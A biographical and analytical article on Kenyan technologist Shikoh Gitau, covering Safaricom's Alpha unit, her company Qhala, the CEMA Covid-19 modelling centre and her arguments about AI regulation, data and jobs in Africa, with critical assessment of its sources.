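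The Carnegie Endowment, where Gitau is a nonresident scholar, credits her with establishing Alpha and calls it Africa's first corporate innovation hub. Crediting her with establishing it overstates her role, because Safaricom had hired Bhattacharya to lead the unit six months before Gitau arrived, and by her own account the company asked her to help set it up. Whether Alpha was the first depends on what counts as a hub rather than an ordinary research or product team. Carnegie doesn't define the term or cite any comparison with other companies, so the claim remains unproven.

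Carnegie also lists her as chief innovation officer. Gitau says she held that post in an acting capacity, presumably after Bhattacharya's departure left it vacant.

### The end of Alpha

Bob Collymore, the chief executive who had persuaded Gitau to join, died in July 2019. By October several senior people had left Alpha, including the product designer Huston Malande. Bright (2019), in *Kenyan telco Safaricom's Alpha incubator faces uncertain future*, reported that the departures and Collymore's death had raised doubts about whether Alpha would continue. An unnamed source quoted in Techweez's *Safaricom's Innovation Arm Alpha Allegedly Faces an Uncertain Future* (2019) expected Safaricom to absorb the unit into the rest of the company, because closing it abruptly would bring bad publicity.

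Gitau remembers a harsher ending, in which the company told her that Alpha no longer existed and that she had to let her team go. She blames the lack of a succession plan, since Alpha had relied on Collymore's backing.

The sources quoted in 2019 also linked Alpha's troubles to Collymore's death, though some of them may have been Gitau's colleagues. But while Collymore was still in charge, Alpha had already lost its leader and had produced only a pilot in its first year. His death may have removed Alpha's protection, but any new chief executive would have found it hard to defend Alpha with such weak results.

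Safaricom's own reasons do not appear in this coverage. Staff were told in an email that Bhattacharya was leaving to pursue other interests, but it included no details about Alpha's future.

Gitau found places at start-ups for much, but not all, of the team. She left Safaricom in January 2020 and founded Qhala the same year.

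## Qhala, her arguments about AI and her current positions, since 2020

After Safaricom closed Alpha, Gitau had about 15 job offers within a week, by her own count. Instead of taking one, she spent time in the United States and Rwanda. Then Jonathan Donner, one of her doctoral supervisors, called and, as she told CIO Africa, offered her either a job or her first client. She objected that she had no company, and he replied that she was going to start one. She called it Qhala, which she translates from Zulu as "to start" or "to spark", and she wants it to last 100 years.

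Gitau gives Qhala's launch date as 4 January 2020 in the Gates Foundation's *Meet the innovators training the next generation of African data experts*. Her travels could not fit between a January departure from Safaricom and that date, so she had probably stopped working there some time before she formally left. Business Daily dates the company to 2019 and names a co-founder, the software engineer Nicholas Loki, whom she doesn't mention in her account for CIO Africa.

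### The company and the trust

Qhala sells its services to companies and governments that want to use digital technology but lack the staff or a plan. Gitau told Metropol TV that off-the-shelf products are often not designed for local conditions, so Qhala does research first and designs something for each client. She took a similar approach in her thesis, spending months with job-seekers before building Ummeli.

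Funding new ideas has been harder. The University of Cape Town's *Qhala Deconstructed Case*, a teaching case from its business school, asks students how the company should fund its QLab, and Gitau discusses the problem in an accompanying podcast. She also co-founded Q-Ventures, a fund that favours women starting their first business. Her Africa Tech Summit biography credits it with 12 early-stage ventures without naming them.

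Qhala Trust is the company's nonprofit arm. Its work includes training in AI, online child safety, decent digital jobs and support for women in AI research. The two overlap in practice, since Qhala's employees write policy briefs based on the trust's courses and Gitau speaks for both. The main advantage of a separate trust is probably that it can join programmes open only to nonprofits.

### Covid-19 modelling and CEMA

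Kenya reported its first Covid-19 case in March 2020, when Qhala was two months old. Gitau's team used data available online to estimate which parts of the country would have the most deaths if the virus spread everywhere. The team accounted for existing illnesses, population and economic status. Gitau showed the estimates to a former colleague in government, who asked whether her team could do more.

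Meanwhile, Thumbi Mwangi, an epidemiologist at the University of Nairobi, was working with a doctoral student on a simple model of how long Kenya would take to reach its first 1,000 and first 10,000 cases. Mwangi had worked on drug-resistant infections with Loice Ombajo, an infectious disease doctor at the same university. Ombajo knew Gitau from a cholera outbreak, when they had used technology to improve contact tracing, and the three began working together.

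The government asked them about oxygen supplies, people's movements and the likely effect of different public health measures. It also asked which kind of shutdown would do the least economic damage. Gitau recalls that her team worked day and night on this question and delivered the results on a Sunday. The next day Kenya's president cited their work on television, attributing it to "the experts". Nobody paid Qhala for the first three months, so she paid her staff from her savings.

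The partnership became the Center for Epidemiological Modelling and Analysis (CEMA) at the University of Nairobi. The university provided the epidemiologists, modellers, clinicians, virologists and computer scientists, while Qhala provided data engineers and data scientists (University of Nairobi, 2021). Qhala's main role in the centre was therefore to prepare and analyse data, although it had made its own estimates in the first weeks.

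The Africa Tech Summit biography lists CEMA among Gitau's innovations and describes it as a platform where health workers and researchers can see government health data. That may describe what Qhala built, but it leaves out most of the centre. CEMA presents her as one of three founders, in text that matches the Gates Foundation's article. The university also leads the centre's current expansion. MESA's *Centre for Epidemiological Modelling and Analysis Phase 2 Incubation* lists $5.02 million for the project from October 2022 to October 2027, with Ombajo in charge.

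There is good evidence that the government used CEMA's work. Nation's *How UoN-based centre helps government manage Covid-19* reported that the centre had been advising on key decisions for 14 months. The centre used health ministry reports to analyse cases, testing rates and the supply of hospital beds and staff.

The effect on the epidemic is much less certain. Gitau says she knows CEMA has saved lives, and cites an unnamed paper from late 2020 that found African governments' early decisions had slowed the virus. But even if those decisions worked, Kenya might have made them without the modelling, since governments around the world were imposing similar restrictions at the time. The Gates Foundation also funds CEMA, so the foundation's article is not a disinterested assessment.

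CEMA has since moved beyond Covid-19 to problems such as drought, waterborne disease and the disruption of ordinary health services. Mwangi told the Gates Foundation that CEMA was training more than 100 people across Africa.

### Training officials and hosting an AI engineer

During the pandemic Qhala also began building AI tools for mental health problems. It later set up Qubit Hub, a research lab whose members work on data analysis, machine learning, physics and policy. Data2X's summary of a podcast interview with Gitau, *Rethinking AI, Why Africa is Poised to Lead the Next Wave* (2026), describes the lab as a shared resource for African innovators.

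Qhala aims much of its published work on AI at government officials. It advertised the first course in *AI 101 Masterclass for Policymakers*. The six-hour course was free and combined case studies with group discussions. Participants received a certificate from Qhala and Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, and access to Apolitical's online material. Qhala Trust ran such masterclasses in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

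Qhala's *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers* justifies the courses by arguing that officials who don't understand how AI systems work may write weak rules, miss useful applications and fail to guard against biased or unexplained automated decisions. Two Qhala employees also turned the discussions into recommendations. Abiero's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* concentrates on managing risk and getting value for money when governments buy AI, and Wamicha's *Inclusive AI Governance* (2026) proposes a framework for public servants. The certificates and briefs show that the courses took place and produced ideas, but a better test would be whether the officials who attended went on to write better rules or buy better systems.

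Qhala also helps bring officials and companies together. It co-organised a forum in Nairobi on 30 January 2026 about AI in developing countries, along with Microsoft and the office of Kenya's technology envoy, according to Swaika (2026), in *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda*.

In December 2026 Qhala Trust was chosen as one of 30 nonprofits to host the first OpenAI Foundation fellows, according to *Qhala Selected for OpenAI Foundation’s $100 Million AI Initiative* (Wakoba, 2026). The fellowship places experienced AI engineers in nonprofits for two years as full-time, paid employees. Fellows get mentoring from OpenAI staff and credits for the company's models, but their hosts may use any provider's technology.

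The $100 million in the headline is the foundation's three-year budget for Frontier for All, the programme that includes the fellowship. Qhala Trust, one of 11 hosts with placements in Kenya, will get one engineer. Applications are open until 6 January 2027, so nobody has started yet. The article quotes Gitau and the foundation's head of product and engineering, who discusses the programme in general rather than Qhala Trust.

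### The argument against early regulation

Gitau's best-known position on AI is that African countries should build up their AI industries before regulating them. Qubit Hub made the case at length in early 2024, in a paper to which she was one of nine contributors. Mwenda, Baru, Chege and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking AI Regulations in Africa*, name four things that an AI industry needs and call them the "four horsemen", after the riders of the biblical apocalypse:

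- **Data sets and data systems** are text, speech and images from African life, together with ways of collecting and labelling them that preserve their context. The Masakhane and Kencorpus projects had started on African languages.
- **Digital infrastructure** means data centres, internet connections and chips. Africa had 95 of the world's 5,065 data centres, less than 2%, for 17% of the world's population. Of the 500 most powerful known computers, one was in Africa, in Morocco.
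- **Talent** includes people who build AI systems and people who use them to get more done.
- **AI markets** exist when people know what AI can do for them and somebody can make money by providing it. African start-ups of every kind raised about $3 billion in 2023. Anthropic alone secured a deal worth up to $4 billion that year.

The paper concludes that regulation is important but "not a priority" until governments have dealt with these shortages. The main precedent it cites is Safaricom's M-Pesa, which began in 2007 and had 56.7 million customers by 2023. Mwenda and colleagues attribute part of M-Pesa's early success to regulators having to catch up with it.

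M-Pesa is a weaker precedent than it looks. According to the paper, existing rules covered it until its growth required new ones, so it is an example of light regulation rather than none. It is also a single success, chosen after the fact, and leaves out new technologies that did harm because nobody had regulated them. In one example from the paper, such harm came well before the industry was mature. Kenyan workers who moderated content and helped to train OpenAI's models went to court over their pay and treatment, and Mwenda and colleagues suggest African labour laws may need rethinking as a result.

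In March 2024 Gitau made the argument in her own name in an article for Tech Policy Press. In *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa*, Gitau and Kitonga (2024) warn that strict rules would stifle innovation and draw attention away from shortages of data, computing power and skills. Training a GPT model cost an estimated $4 million or more, and students in some African countries had to go abroad or study remotely to take any AI course. Gitau and Kitonga consider existing privacy and data protection laws sufficient for now.

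They also say that most African countries have almost none of the institutions needed to enforce AI rules. This is a good reason not to copy the European Union's AI Act, which requires a large bureaucracy. But a country that cannot enforce an AI law may struggle to enforce its data protection law too, which makes it harder to accept that current law is enough. Qhala sells digital services, so it would benefit from the public investment that Gitau recommends.

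Kenyans debated the question on the mailing list of KICTANet, a technology policy group, after Kaberi (2024) shared a paper, apparently the one from Qubit Hub, in *Should we regulate AI in Africa?* Lawrence Muchilwa criticised a 2023 Kenyan bill on robotics and AI as a way to restrict entry to the field and enrich a few people. This partly supports Gitau's fear of bad regulation. But Muchilwa also wanted some rules early, so that Kenya would not have to catch up once AI systems were out of control. Adam Lane asked where existing law fell short, for instance if someone used a faked video to start a riot. Lane's question is more useful than asking whether to regulate now or later, because the law already provides remedies for some harms but not others.

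Gitau still opposes sweeping restrictions, but she now spends less effort arguing that regulation can wait and more helping officials design it. In a 2025 podcast interview reported by The American Bazaar, she called for measures to protect human life and dignity and for regulation that develops gradually alongside the technology. By January 2026, according to Data2X, she was praising African governments for policies that allow experiments while managing real risks.

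### African data in return for computing power

Gitau told CIO Africa that when a conference invited her to talk about AI in Africa in 2023, she kept answering that there wasn't any, because Africans lacked the data to train models. In the same account, she says that the rest of the world has no data like Africa's. These statements can both be true because people speak African languages and visit African clinics every day, but few organisations have recorded the speech or turned the clinics' records into training data. Data2X gives the example of Swahili, which millions of people speak but whose idioms, context and tone AI models miss.

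She sees this shortage as giving Africans bargaining power. She argues that AI companies will need African data if they want systems that work for everyone, and that Africans should ask for benefits in return, including computing capacity on the continent, training for young people and help finding uses for the data.

The bargain depends on Africans being able to refuse. Companies can already collect whatever is on the open web, and if one government turns them down, they can approach another. Once they have copied a data set, the seller has little left to bargain with. Medical records and new recordings of speech would give African negotiators more power, but individual consent also matters most for these data, and Gitau does not explain who would consent or who would receive the benefits.

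The payment could also create dependence. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, draws on research in Kenya to argue that attempts to gain national control over data and technology can sometimes deepen a country's dependence. Jani is writing about digital sovereignty in general, but the objection also applies to Gitau's proposal. A data centre in Nairobi would not give Kenyans much control if a foreign company owned the machines, set the prices and supplied the software.

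Gitau's demand for training is a partial answer, since people who can build and run their own systems depend less on one supplier. But training doesn't determine who would own the computers. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship in developing countries, argues that the profits from AI go to those who control data and computing power. If so, a promise to build on the continent would not be enough, and Africans would need to secure ownership or guaranteed access.

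The OpenAI fellowship provides skilled staff and access to computing, which are some of the things Gitau asked for. However, the credits pay for using OpenAI's models and do not add computing capacity in Africa. Nothing in Wakoba's report suggests that Qhala Trust gave data in exchange.

### Health and jobs

Gitau often says that AI is "a matter of life and death" for Africans, whereas people in richer countries treat it as a convenience. Her main example is medicine. She says there are 3,500 people per doctor and imagines a patient sending a photo of a symptom to a chatbot. She argues that a diagnosis with 80% accuracy is "better than no diagnosis at all".

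That depends on what kind of mistakes the tool makes. Suppose five in every 100 people who send a photo have a serious disease. A program that told everybody they were healthy would be 95% accurate but would miss all five. Some of those five might then put off a clinic visit they would otherwise have made. Gitau's argument is more convincing for a tool that rarely misses serious cases and sends doubtful ones to a nurse or doctor, even if its overall accuracy is lower.

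On jobs, she argues from population trends that Europe is ageing and needs workers, while Africa has a young population that needs jobs. Europe can either admit more migrants or send the jobs to Africa, and she is preparing for the second, which she says requires talent, skills, infrastructure, policy and a market. This list largely overlaps with the four horsemen, except that policy replaces data. Including policy fits her views on regulation, since she has always wanted governments to invest in the industry rather than restrict it.

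Mwenda and colleagues suggest data labelling, or marking up examples for AI systems to learn from, as a source of work. They compare it to the call centres that helped India to grow and say it could pay up to $700 a month. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center is more pessimistic, noting that 60% of Africans are under 25 and that automation threatens the entry-level jobs that usually absorb young workers. Data labelling and call-centre work are both vulnerable to automation, so training large numbers of people for them would be risky.

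Gitau told CIO Africa that Kenya was selling its young people as a "raw material" and needed to add value first, so that they could command higher pay. More advanced skills would help, but AI is also getting better at skilled office work, so her plan for jobs depends on how long employers will keep needing people for the work she is training them to do.

### Current positions and honours

Gitau is a nonresident scholar in the technology and international affairs programme of the Carnegie Endowment. Her work there includes a May 2026 video interview, *Building Global Tech Solutions from Kenya* (Jahangeer and Gitau, 2026), which covers her career and her views on health, employment and AI. Sinapis' *Dr. Shikoh Gitau* lists her on the Kenya advisory board of an organisation that trains entrepreneurs.

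Carnegie's biography lists five further board seats. It gives only initials for three of the bodies, including WiDEF (the Women in the Digital Economy Fund) and ANU (presumably Africa Nazarene University, where she studied). The sources for these seats and her two recent awards are biographies, not announcements by the organisations.

| Position or honour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of Qhala | In post in December 2026 | Wakoba |
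| Nonresident scholar, Carnegie Endowment | Listed in 2026 | Carnegie's own site |
| Kenya advisory board, Sinapis | Undated | Sinapis |
| Boards of WiDEF, Longhorn, the Open Institute, ANU and IPSL | Listed in 2026 | Carnegie's biography only |
| Managing partner of Q-Ventures | Undated | Africa Tech Summit biography only |
| Ecosystem Builder of the Year, ASEB Summit | Undated | Tech Policy Press biography only |
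| Women in STEM Champion of the Year | Undated | Tech Policy Press biography only |
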